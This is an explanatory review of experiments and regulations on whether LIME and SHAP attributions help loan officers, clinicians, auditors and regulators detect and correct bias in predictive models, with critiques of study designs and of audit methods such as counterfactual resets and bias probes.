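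Participants judged ten applications with the AI's predictions, answered questions about the AI's fairness, learned something about its bias, and then judged ten more. In each round, the AI predicted that three of the five men and two of the five women would repay. Some participants also saw a bar chart of how much each listed fact had contributed to the prediction. The researchers did not mention fairness until after the first round.

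The table shows how the bar charts changed the results of the first round. An asterisk marks a change that was still statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests.

| Effect of adding explanations | AI uses sex | AI uses university |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the AI's fairness, from 1 to 5 | −0.89* | +0.11 |
| People giving unfairness as a reason for disagreeing with the AI | +33 points* | −3 points |
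| Women accepted | −13 points* | −7 points* |
| Men accepted | −4 points | 0 |
| Women's acceptance rate divided by men's | −0.13* | −0.10* |

The charts revealed the bias when they had a bar for sex, but not when they had a bar for university. In both cases, people accepted fewer women. Each participant judged five women, so a fall of 13 percentage points is equivalent to about two in three participants accepting one fewer woman. On average, people who were better at recognizing that the AI was unfair to women also followed the AI more closely.

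The participants' written reasons suggest how this happened. Without charts, people used their own opinions of a university or counted a degree in the applicant's favour. With charts, some read the AI's weights as facts about the colleges, and one wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college". When the chart showed sex, many participants wrote that they were trying to ignore it, and those who mentioned it usually did not predict that a woman would pay late. Presumably those who did not mention it gave it some weight.

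Poor fidelity can't explain these results. Each bar was a term from the logistic regression's own formula, so there was no surrogate model or sampling that could introduce error. The charts left out most of the AI's 15 inputs, but the bars for sex and university were exact, so a more accurate version of LIME or SHAP would have made no difference.

The charts also raised accuracy, by 4 points for the AI that used sex and 2 points for the one that used the university. These gains are little evidence of better judgement, because the researchers had built the data so that women repaid less often, and anyone who accepted fewer women would therefore tend to score higher.

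The experiment also included no unbiased AI, so a low fairness rating was always the right answer. The results therefore can't show whether the charts would have made people suspicious of a fair model too.

### Telling people about the bias

Between the rounds, Goyal and colleagues told all participants that the AI had accepted women at about 65% of the rate for men, below the 80% minimum in a US guideline on discrimination. Some of the participants whose AI used the university also learned which colleges women mostly attend. The others heard only that a model can discriminate through proxies, with an example about postcodes and race.

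| Change from round one to round two | Charts? | Fairness rating | Women accepted | Women's rate ÷ men's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI uses sex, bias disclosed | No | −0.29 | +6 points | +0.09 |
| AI uses sex, bias disclosed | Yes | −0.01 | +8 points* | +0.09 |
| AI uses university, bias disclosed | No | −0.21 | +3 points | +0.04 |
| AI uses university, bias disclosed | Yes | −0.43* | +7 points* | +0.10* |
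| AI uses university, bias and colleges disclosed | No | −0.42* | +8 points | +0.06 |
| AI uses university, bias and colleges disclosed | Yes | −0.66* | +10 points* | +0.16* |

In the study's best result, shown in the last row, people who had charts and knew about the women's colleges became more aware of the unfairness and accepted more women, while the acceptance rate for men barely changed.

However, disclosure seems mostly to have undone the harm that the charts did. The charts had already reduced the ratio by 0.10 in the first round, so these participants started from a lower point. The ratio was only 0.03 higher for people who had both charts and full disclosure than for people who had neither, which could easily be chance. For the AI that used sex, the difference was 0.01.

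It isn't clear that charts make disclosure more effective, either. Full disclosure raised the ratio by 0.16 with charts and 0.06 without them, but the difference is only about 1.6 times its standard error. Everyone who judged a second round received some disclosure, so practice, or the fairness questions after the first round, may account for part of the change.

Knowing about the bias did not always lead participants to correct it. One agreed with the AI because "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to". Others struggled to remember which universities were women's colleges. People who generally trusted AI more were less likely to notice the bias when it was based on university, though not when it was based on sex.

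A bank that can tell its loan officers all this already knows that its model is biased, and would usually do better to fix the model. Goyal and colleagues reply that an organisation can't always do so, for example when it only has access to the model through someone else's software.

### When do people call a prediction unfair?

*Explaining Models* (Dodge, Liao and colleagues, 2019) provides a better test of detection, because some participants judged a biased model and others judged a corrected one. In the study, 160 online workers rated the fairness of predictions about whether defendants would reoffend. Both models were logistic regressions trained on COMPAS records. The biased model gave being African American a weight of 0.177. For the corrected model, the researchers altered the training data to reduce racial bias, which changed the weight to −0.036.

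Each person rated the fairness of six predictions on a scale from 1 to 7. In two of the six cases, the biased model would have made a different prediction for a defendant of another race with the same record. People rated the corrected model as fairer than the biased one, and those two cases as less fair than the other four.

How well they told these cases apart depended on the type of explanation. Each person saw one of four:

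- **Weights:** the model's weight for every feature, drawn as a row of plus or minus signs.
- **Group statistics:** the share of past defendants with each characteristic who had the predicted outcome.
- **Similar cases:** what happened to past defendants with the same or nearly the same record.
- **Single changes:** which changes to this defendant's record would have reversed the prediction.

The last two explain the individual case, and they generally separated the two kinds of case better than the first two did. The clearest difference was between single changes and weights (p = 0.02). A list of single changes can show explicitly that a defendant's prediction would have been different if he had been white.

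A chart of weights can't show which decisions depended on race. Race had a small weight, so it changed the outcome only for defendants near the threshold, but the chart shows the same short row of signs for race in every case. SHAP attributions for such a model would have much the same weakness.

The experiment probably makes unfair decisions look easier to detect than they would be in practice. Race was decisive in a third of the cases participants saw but in only about 2% of the test data, so someone reviewing ordinary cases would come across such decisions far less often.

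Participants' existing opinions also affected their judgments. About a third thought race was fair or neutral to consider, and they did not rate the biased model lower than the corrected one. Those who already trusted machine learning were especially reassured by explanations of the model as a whole. The same chart can therefore raise one reader's opinion of a model and lower another's. This part of the analysis is more tentative, because explanations based on single changes were significantly better at exposing the biased model only after the researchers accounted for prior opinions.

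### Which recommendations do people override?

Dodge and colleagues asked people only for ratings, which may not predict how they use the model's advice. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) measured both in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*. They asked 600 people to read 14 short biographies and use an AI's recommendation to help decide whether each biography described a professor or a teacher.

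The researchers trained two logistic regressions. One used only words related to the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten". The other used only words that indicate a person's sex, including pronouns and words such as "husband". They picked biographies for which both models made the same recommendation. A third of the participants saw LIME's highlights for the first model, a third saw them for the second, and the rest saw no explanation.

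The AI's recommendations followed gender stereotypes. It mislabeled three of the four female professors as teachers and three of the four male teachers as professors. It did not make these mistakes with any of the three male professors or three female teachers.

Participants rated the AI's fairness at 3.5 out of 5 when the highlights showed job words and 2.5 when they showed gendered words. The recommendations were identical, so this difference came entirely from the highlights. Participants who gave the lowest ratings overrode 52% of the recommendations, while those who gave the highest overrode 31%. *When Should Humans Override AI?*, an article by Gallaga from De-Arteaga's university, puts the difference between the two kinds of highlights at 4.5 percentage points.

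The extra overrides did not improve accuracy. People were right 59.5% of the time without explanations, 56.9% with job words and 58.0% with gendered words, and these differences could be due to chance. When people overrode the AI more often, they corrected more of its mistakes but also changed more of its correct answers to wrong ones.

Even so, the gendered highlights made error rates more equal. Without explanations, people mistook 41.3% of the women professors and 21.9% of the men professors for teachers, a gap of about 19 points. With gendered highlights, the gap fell to 9.7 points, partly because people made fewer mistakes about women and partly because they made more about men. Schoeffer and colleagues therefore distinguish correcting errors from shifting them between groups, a difference an auditor would miss by looking only at the gap.

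Highlighting job words had the opposite effect and widened the gap. These explanations were faithful, since the model used only job words. But its recommendations were just as lopsided as the other model's, and the highlights gave people no reason to doubt them. The women's colleges in the loan experiment caused the same problem, because bias is hard to see in a correct explanation when it works through features that seem acceptable.

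In *The Effects of AI Biases and Explanations on Human Decision Fairness*, Wang, Liang and Yin (2023) tested SHAP with 459 participants who had money at stake. The participants acted as travel agents and bid for one-night rentals in New York. They earned most by bidding as low as possible without going below the host's secret asking price. For each listing, they saw 21 facts, including the host's race. Most participants also saw an AI's estimate of the asking price, and some of those participants saw the facts coloured red or blue according to their SHAP values.

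The researchers measured fairness as the average bid to Black hosts minus the average bid to white hosts, each as a share of the client's budget. For two nearly identical listings, one from a Black host and one from a white host, the median difference was zero without explanations and −0.036 with them (p = 0.032). On a budget of $200, that is about $7 less for the Black host. Across all ten listings, the median difference was −0.011 without explanations and −0.023 with them (p = 0.025).

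Wang and colleagues suggest that people used the explanations to justify the AI's bias as a real pattern in the market. Participants had some reason to do so, because comparable listings averaged $135 a night from Black hosts and $162 from white hosts. A participant who noticed that race lowered the AI's estimate could earn more by following the estimate, so noticing the bias could make the final bids less fair. The study doesn't report whether participants thought the AI was biased, so we can't tell who missed the bias and who used it.

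The published test also combines two AIs, one much more biased than the other. The explanations for the less biased AI gave race very little weight, so most of the effect should have come from the more biased one. When participants then bid on ten more listings without the AI, the groups no longer differed in fairness. However, participants had used the AI for only ten bids, and nobody had told them how those bids turned out.

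These results seem to conflict. Showing people that an AI used sex or race led them to treat women and Black hosts worse in two experiments, but led them to correct for stereotypes in the experiment with biographies. A likely reason is how much of the explanation sex or race took up. Sex was one of six bars in the loan charts, and race was one of 21 facts in the rental listings, so the rest of the explanation looked sensible. In the biography experiment, the model that used only gendered words looked absurd as well as unfair. A bank's explanations would look more like those in the loan and rental experiments. But none of the three experiments varied how much of the explanation sex or race took up, and they also differed in the task and in what participants were paid for.

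### Clinicians and a model with a systematic fault

The participants in the studies above were all members of the public. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested 457 hospital clinicians on written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The researchers randomly assigned them to see an AI's predictions with or without explanations. These explanations were heat maps laid over the chest X-ray, rather than the tables of attributions that LIME and SHAP produce for loans.

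Some of the predictions came from a standard model and others from models with a deliberate fault. One faulty model diagnosed heart failure in patients with a high body mass index.

| Model | Change in accuracy, predictions only | Change in accuracy, predictions and heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Systematically biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are relative to the clinicians' accuracy without AI, which was 73.0%. With the biased models, heat maps recovered 2.3 points of the lost accuracy (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The heat maps may have helped a little, but clinicians who saw them still did much worse than clinicians without AI.

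This test measured accuracy, not fairness between groups. It is relevant because a fault tied to body mass index or age harms a particular group of patients, and the heat maps should have revealed it by highlighting the wrong part of the X-ray. Most of the clinicians' errors remained even with the heat maps.

Heat maps may add little even when the model is sound. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The last increase was not statistically significant. In the fraud reviews described earlier, explanations increased people's confidence more than their accuracy.

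### Charts of the bias itself

An organisation could explain the bias itself, rather than explain a prediction and hope that people spot the bias. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) designed a chart that does this in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*. Of these experiments, theirs is the closest to testing a per-group explanation. A dashed line on the chart shows how much the AI's accuracy in recommending that parole be denied differs between two ethnic groups, and bars show how much each feature contributes to the difference.

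They propose calculating the bars by shuffling one feature at a time among the people in the data. If $S$ is the gap and $S_{kj}$ is the gap after the $k$th of $K$ shuffles of feature $j$, the feature's bar is

$$i_j = S - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} S_{kj}$$

If shuffling prior convictions reduces a gap of 20 points to 14, prior convictions get a bar of 6 points. Unlike Shapley shares, the bars for all the features need not add up to the gap.

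In the experiment, 48 people made parole decisions about profiles adapted from COMPAS records. The researchers balanced the profiles so that race and sex carried no information about reoffending. They also generated the AI's advice and the charts artificially. The advice was right half the time, and the charts showed high bias for half the decisions. Participants correctly identified the size of the bias 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time.

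Daish and colleagues report that people made significantly fairer decisions with the charts than alone. For each person, they measured the absolute difference between groups in the share of candidates denied parole. But people made more decisions in the conditions with AI, which strongly affects this measure. The last row of the table shows the calculated average gap people would have if they ignored the profiles and tossed a coin.

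| | No AI | AI advice | AI advice and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per person | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Gap in denials by race, in points | 27.1 | 18.8 | 14.4 |
| Gap in denials by sex, in points | 22.9 | 18.8 | 11.7 |
| Gap from coin tosses, in points | 27.3 | 19.6 | 14.0 |

With eight decisions, a person sees four candidates of each race, so denying two of one and three of the other makes a gap of 25 points. Gaps like this shrink as the number of decisions grows, even if nobody becomes fairer. Daish and colleagues say that a simulation before the study found no significant effect from the unequal numbers of decisions. But the measured gaps are so close to the gaps that coin tosses would produce that most or all of the improvement could be an artefact.

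The study's other main gain has a similar weakness. The average share of denials that were correct rose from 45% without AI to 63% with the chart. But half the candidates reoffended and people were right about 60% of the time in every condition, so at least 55% of all denials must have been correct. The average could have been 45% if people who denied nobody were counted as 0% correct, and a person is more likely to deny nobody in 8 decisions than in 32.

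A fairer test would use the same number of decisions in each condition. It would also be useful to know whether people rejected the AI's advice more often when the chart showed high bias, since that is what the chart is for. Overall agreement with the AI was similar without the chart (59%) and with it (57%). Participants found the system harder to use with the chart, rating it 65 out of 100, compared with 73 for the AI's advice alone.

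### Explanations of unequal quality

None of these experiments gave people better explanations for one group than for another, so they don't test whether a fidelity gap leads to unequal decisions. That link was only an assumption in the simulation of an admissions officer described earlier. The experiments also didn't show people SHAP values averaged separately for women and men.

*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* tested whether clinicians believed explanations blindly. In ten cases, the researchers shuffled the contributions among the features without telling the clinicians, so that the explanation no longer matched the recommended dose. They compared how correct and faulty explanations affected the clinicians' decisions. A study of lending could adapt this method by shuffling the contributions for half of the women and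 half of the men in one condition, and for only the women in another, while keeping the predictions the same.

It is unclear which group inaccurate explanations would harm. In the loan experiment, exact explanations of a biased AI reduced the number of women accepted, so more women might have been accepted if the charts for their applications had been wrong.

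## Do LIME and SHAP give regulators and auditors what they need?

SHAP can help a US lender draft the reasons for refusing a loan, but neither SHAP nor LIME supplies everything that US and EU rules require. An auditor who can run the model usually learns more by changing its inputs and recording the results than by reading attributions, though attributions are useful for deciding which inputs to change.

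### Reasons for refusal in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give the principal reasons for refusing credit. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires those reasons to be specific, so a lender can't simply write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The rules prescribe no method for finding the reasons and discourage listing more than four, according to Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk Models?* (2026) notes that lenders commonly turn to SHAP and LIME.

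The official commentary lets a lender compare the applicant with the average applicant or with people who scored at or just above the pass mark. The two comparisons can produce different reasons for a refusal. Suppose the loan model's pass mark is 0.4, so the lender approves everyone with a high income and refuses an applicant with a low income and a short history. When SHAP compares her with all applicants, it gives her income −0.175 and her history −0.075, and the notice would list both. When it compares her with people who just passed, who have a high income and a short history, it gives her income −0.30 and her history zero. The second answer is better, because a long history would have raised her score only from 0.2 to 0.3, which is still below the pass mark.

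An attribution list also omits any rule the lender applies outside the model. If the lender refuses everyone with a bankruptcy on file, the bankruptcy is the reason for the refusal, whatever the model's score. The lender must also turn technical features into reasons that an applicant can understand.

In a 2022 circular on credit decisions made with complex algorithms, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) reminded lenders to validate the accuracy of explanation methods that approximate a model, but did not specify how. CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists the circular as withdrawn on May 12, 2025. Lenders must still give reasons, because that duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, but they no longer have the circular's explicit reminder to check their explanation methods.

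The rules on gaps between groups have changed more. Regulation B had long recognised disparate impact, or discrimination through a neutral practice that harms a protected group without sufficient justification. In April 2026 the CFPB published a rule removing disparate impact from the regulation, effective July 21, 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* cautions that courts may not accept the bureau's reading of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement and was looking instead for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. Mortgage lenders are also subject to the Fair Housing Act, under which the Supreme Court has recognised disparate impact.

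A feature-by-feature breakdown of the loan model's 0.10 gap is therefore less useful to the CFPB than it once was, though the bureau would still want to know whether the bank used applicants' sex directly.

### Explanations under EU law

In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a case that began when a mobile phone company refused someone a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that EU data protection law entitles people to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A copy of a complex formula is not enough. The Court suggested that a company could explain how far different personal data would have led to a different result. If the company objects that this would expose a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's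 interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

An attribution list doesn't provide the kind of explanation the Court suggested. With a threshold of 0.6, the bank refuses the applicant with a high income and a short history. She learns less from SHAP's −0.125 for her history than from the fact that a long history would have got her the loan, which the bank can find out by running the model once more. The words "actually applied" also make fidelity matter, because a poorly fitting LIME surrogate describes a procedure the bank did not use.

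Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions based on certain high-risk systems, including most systems that score people's creditworthiness. The right covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. The organisation using the system must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Attributions may help explain the main elements, but they don't show whether a loan officer reviewed the score, what threshold the bank used, or whether anyone could have overridden the model.

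Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main requirements for high-risk systems, which are in a different chapter from Article 86. A delay to those requirements could also affect which systems count as high-risk for Article 86, so lenders should check the current consolidated text.

### Do the tools find the right reasons?

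Blattner and colleagues tested explanation tools on US credit records in a joint project between the research organisation FinRegLab and Stanford researchers. Seven companies took part with commercial tools. The researchers added open-source versions of LIME, SHAP and permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values and measures how much accuracy drops.

The data covered more than 600,000 people who applied for credit cards in 2011 and 2012. The researchers built four models to predict default. A logistic regression and a small neural network used 44 features each, while an XGBoost model and a larger neural network used 652.

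For each of 3,000 refused applicants, the tools picked four features as the reasons. The researchers then ran two tests. In the first, they found another applicant with similar values for those four features and checked whether the model would approve that applicant. If the four features explain the refusal, the model should usually refuse the second applicant too. In the second test, they changed the four features in the refused applicant's favour and measured the change in predicted risk.

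| How the four features were chosen | Lookalikes approved, 652-feature models | Change in risk, 652-feature models | Lookalikes approved, logistic regression | Change in risk, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest positive SHAP values | 4% | −4 points | 9% | −7 points |
| LIME | 28% | +1 point | 18% | −12 points |
| At random | 33% | 0 | 27% | +1 point |

On the larger models, LIME did little better than chance in the first test and no better than chance in the second. On the logistic regression, LIME lowered the predicted risk more than SHAP did, probably because its linear approximation suits that model.

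The SHAP row covers four tools that chose the features that most raised an applicant's risk. Two other SHAP tools ranked features by the size of their attributions and ignored the sign. With the worse of these two, the larger models approved 24% of the lookalikes. In the loan model, for example, the largest attribution for the refused applicant with a high income and a short history is the +0.175 for income, so a tool that ignored signs would wrongly give her high income as the main reason for refusing her.

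Two of the three LIME tools also ignored signs, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair to LIME. But the larger models still approved 20% of the lookalikes with the best LIME tool and 6% with the worst of the four SHAP tools in the table.

The lookalike test also has a weakness, because a feature that the model ignores can do well if it is closely correlated with features that the model uses. The second test avoids this problem, but its effects were small. Even with the best tool, changing the four features would have got only 15% of applicants approved by the larger models.

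### How far did the tools disagree?

Two tools could give the same applicant different reasons for the same refusal. On the larger models, pairs of the four better SHAP tools shared an average of 1.8 features out of four, and pairs of LIME tools shared 0.3. On the logistic regression, the averages were 2.4 for SHAP and 1.1 for LIME.

Blattner and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreement between good tools disappears when similar features, such as different measures of late payment, count as one. But for individual refusals, the better SHAP tools still shared only 2.3 reasons out of four on the larger models when the researchers grouped features into 14 categories. With just four categories, such as "mortgage" and "credit card", the tools shared 3.1 reasons, but a notice that gave only the type of loan would hardly be specific.

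The companies also tried to find each applicant a realistic route to approval within a year. For the logistic regression, their suggestions worked for 80% of applicants and averaged eight changes. For XGBoost, they worked for 36% and averaged 62 changes, a quarter of them larger than any the researchers had seen in the data. About a third of applicants received reasons and suggestions with no feature in common, so a lender that wants to offer advice needs to calculate it separately from the reasons.

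### Finding the sources of a group gap

In another task, the tools listed the ten features that contributed most to the gap between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants. The researchers inferred race and ethnicity from names and addresses. To test the lists, they reweighted the data so that a listed feature had the same distribution in both groups. They then recalculated the approval ratio, the minority approval rate divided by the white approval rate.

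For XGBoost, equalising the top three features raised the ratio by 0.24 on average, compared with 0.10 for three random features. When the researchers equalised one feature at a time across all four models, tools that used SHAP beat random choice in 98% of comparisons. Tools that used LIME or permutation importance did so in 88%, and three tools that ignored feature importance did so in 19%. LIME's weakness on individual refusals therefore did not carry over to this task.

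But reweighting also changes everything correlated with the listed features. When the researchers changed only the ten listed features, the XGBoost model's approval ratio improved for just 4% of the lists. The average ratio fell from 0.63 to 0.51, even though the gap in average predicted risk narrowed slightly. A list can thus point to a real difference between the groups without showing which inputs to change.

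Leaving the listed features out of the model did not work well either, because it barely reduced the gap and often made predictions much less accurate. Automated searches that trained many alternative models found better combinations of fairness and accuracy. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) concludes that the best ways to manage fairness did not necessarily begin with explaining the model.

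These models had not gone through the reviews a bank would carry out before using them, so the exact figures may not apply to real lenders. The tests are easier to transfer. A bank could run the lookalike test on its own refusals, which is one answer to the question the CFPB's circular left open.

### Testing the decisions directly

Some audits don't require explanations. New York City's Local Law 144 requires an annual independent bias audit of automated hiring tools, based on selection rates and the ratios between them. An auditor can measure such rates easily. With about 770 people from each group, the estimated gap between two groups' selection rates will be within five percentage points of the true gap 95% of the time. But the gap doesn't show which individuals lost out.

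Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, proposes checking each decision. The auditor resets the protected attributes and any chosen proxies to the values of a favoured group, runs the model again, and sees whether the decision changes. If $s(x)$ is the original score and $s(x_0)$ the score after the reset, the shift is

$$\Delta(x) = s(x) - s(x_0)$$

Barach tested this with a logistic regression on the Adult census data, which stood in for hiring records. The model used sex, race and whether a person was over 40. The reset changed 8.0% of 14,653 decisions. Barach then compared several ways of ranking the decisions to see which put the changed ones near the top.

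| Ranking by | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Size of the shift | 0.963 |
| Closeness to the threshold | 0.883 |
| Membership of a disadvantaged group | 0.672 |
| Protected features' share of total attribution size | 0.265 |

An AUROC of 0.265 is worse than guessing, so the changed decisions tended to have smaller protected shares than the others. To see why the share can mislead, suppose the bank in the loan model subtracts 0.1 from every woman's score and approves anyone who scores at least 0.45. With all applicants as the background, being a woman gets an attribution of −0.05.

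| Woman's income | Credit history | Score | Score if she were a man | Does the decision change? | Sex's share of attribution size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Short | 0.10 | 0.20 | No | 16.7% |
| Low | Long | 0.20 | 0.30 | No | 14.3% |
| High | Short | 0.40 | 0.50 | Yes | 14.3% |
| High | Long | 0.70 | 0.80 | No | 12.5% |

Sex decides the outcome only for women with a high income and a short history. The share is largest for women the bank would have refused anyway, because the share does not depend on the threshold.

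This fault is specific to the share. Barach's own algebra shows that, for a linear model with the favoured group as the reference, the attributions of the protected features add up to exactly the shift. An auditor could find every changed decision by comparing that total with each applicant's distance from the threshold. In the example, being a woman lowers the third applicant's score by 0.10, and she missed the threshold by 0.05.

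The 0.963 is also less impressive than it looks, because Barach uses the same recalculation to define which decisions changed. An auditor who has run the model twice can compare the two decisions directly and doesn't need a ranking.

Most of the changed decisions also went in an unexpected direction. The reset reversed a rejection in only 0.9% of all decisions. In the other 7.1%, people who advanced would have been rejected after the reset, which should not happen if everyone receives the favoured group's values. Barach treats people over 40 as disadvantaged, but they tend to earn more in the Adult data, so the reset may have lowered their scores. These successful candidates probably had large attributions for education and working hours, which would make their protected shares small. The 0.265 may partly reflect these cases.

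Direct testing also reveals only the effects of features the auditor thinks to change. When Barach corrected all the changed decisions, women's selection rate rose from 8% to 45% of men's, still below the 80% guideline, because education and working hours also differ between the sexes. In the original loan model, resetting sex would change nothing. The auditor would also have to reset credit history, which would require first deciding whether to treat it as a proxy.

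### Bias probes

*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) compares groups without explaining individual decisions. A bias probe is a function that compares the model's outputs for members of different groups. The auditor starts with a pool of cases and chooses each query based on the earlier answers. The auditor then estimates the largest gap between any two groups and identifies the kinds of cases where the gap is large or small.

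For the original loan model with a threshold of 0.6, such a report might show that the whole gap is among people with high incomes. The bank approves 25% of the women and 75% of the men in that group, and nobody with a low income. SHAP would instead attribute the gap to credit history. Together, the two findings show who is affected and which fact separates them.

Probes also address two practical problems with outside audits. A bank may fear that an auditor could use its answers to copy its model, but Ajarra and Basu prove that it is computationally hard in general to choose a limited set of queries that would identify the model. The bank may also falsify answers to hide a gap. Ajarra and Basu's method can tolerate some false answers if the chance of a false answer stays below one half. A bank that falsified most of its answers could still defeat the audit, so the auditor would need some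 way to check the answers against real decisions.

### Using attributions to choose what to test

The best argument for keeping attributions is that auditors can't test every combination of features, and SHAP can produce a useful shortlist. A model with 652 features has 212,226 pairs of features, so testing each pair for one applicant would take at least that many runs. A shortlist of four features has only 15 possible combinations. In the FinRegLab tests, changing the four features with the largest positive SHAP values lowered the predicted risk on the larger models, while changing four random features did not.

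The auditor should add some features that SHAP did not pick, including likely proxies for protected attributes and a few random features for comparison. The proxies matter because a bank can deliberately build a model whose attributions hide them. If changing the random features alters as many decisions as changing the shortlisted ones, the shortlist is no help.

To check for a gap between groups, the auditor would first measure the difference in approval rates, so that a misleading attribution could not hide it. The auditor could then use a breakdown by feature to choose which records to check and which changes to try. An applicant can't run such tests herself, but the bank can run them for her and state in the refusal notice which changes would have led to approval.
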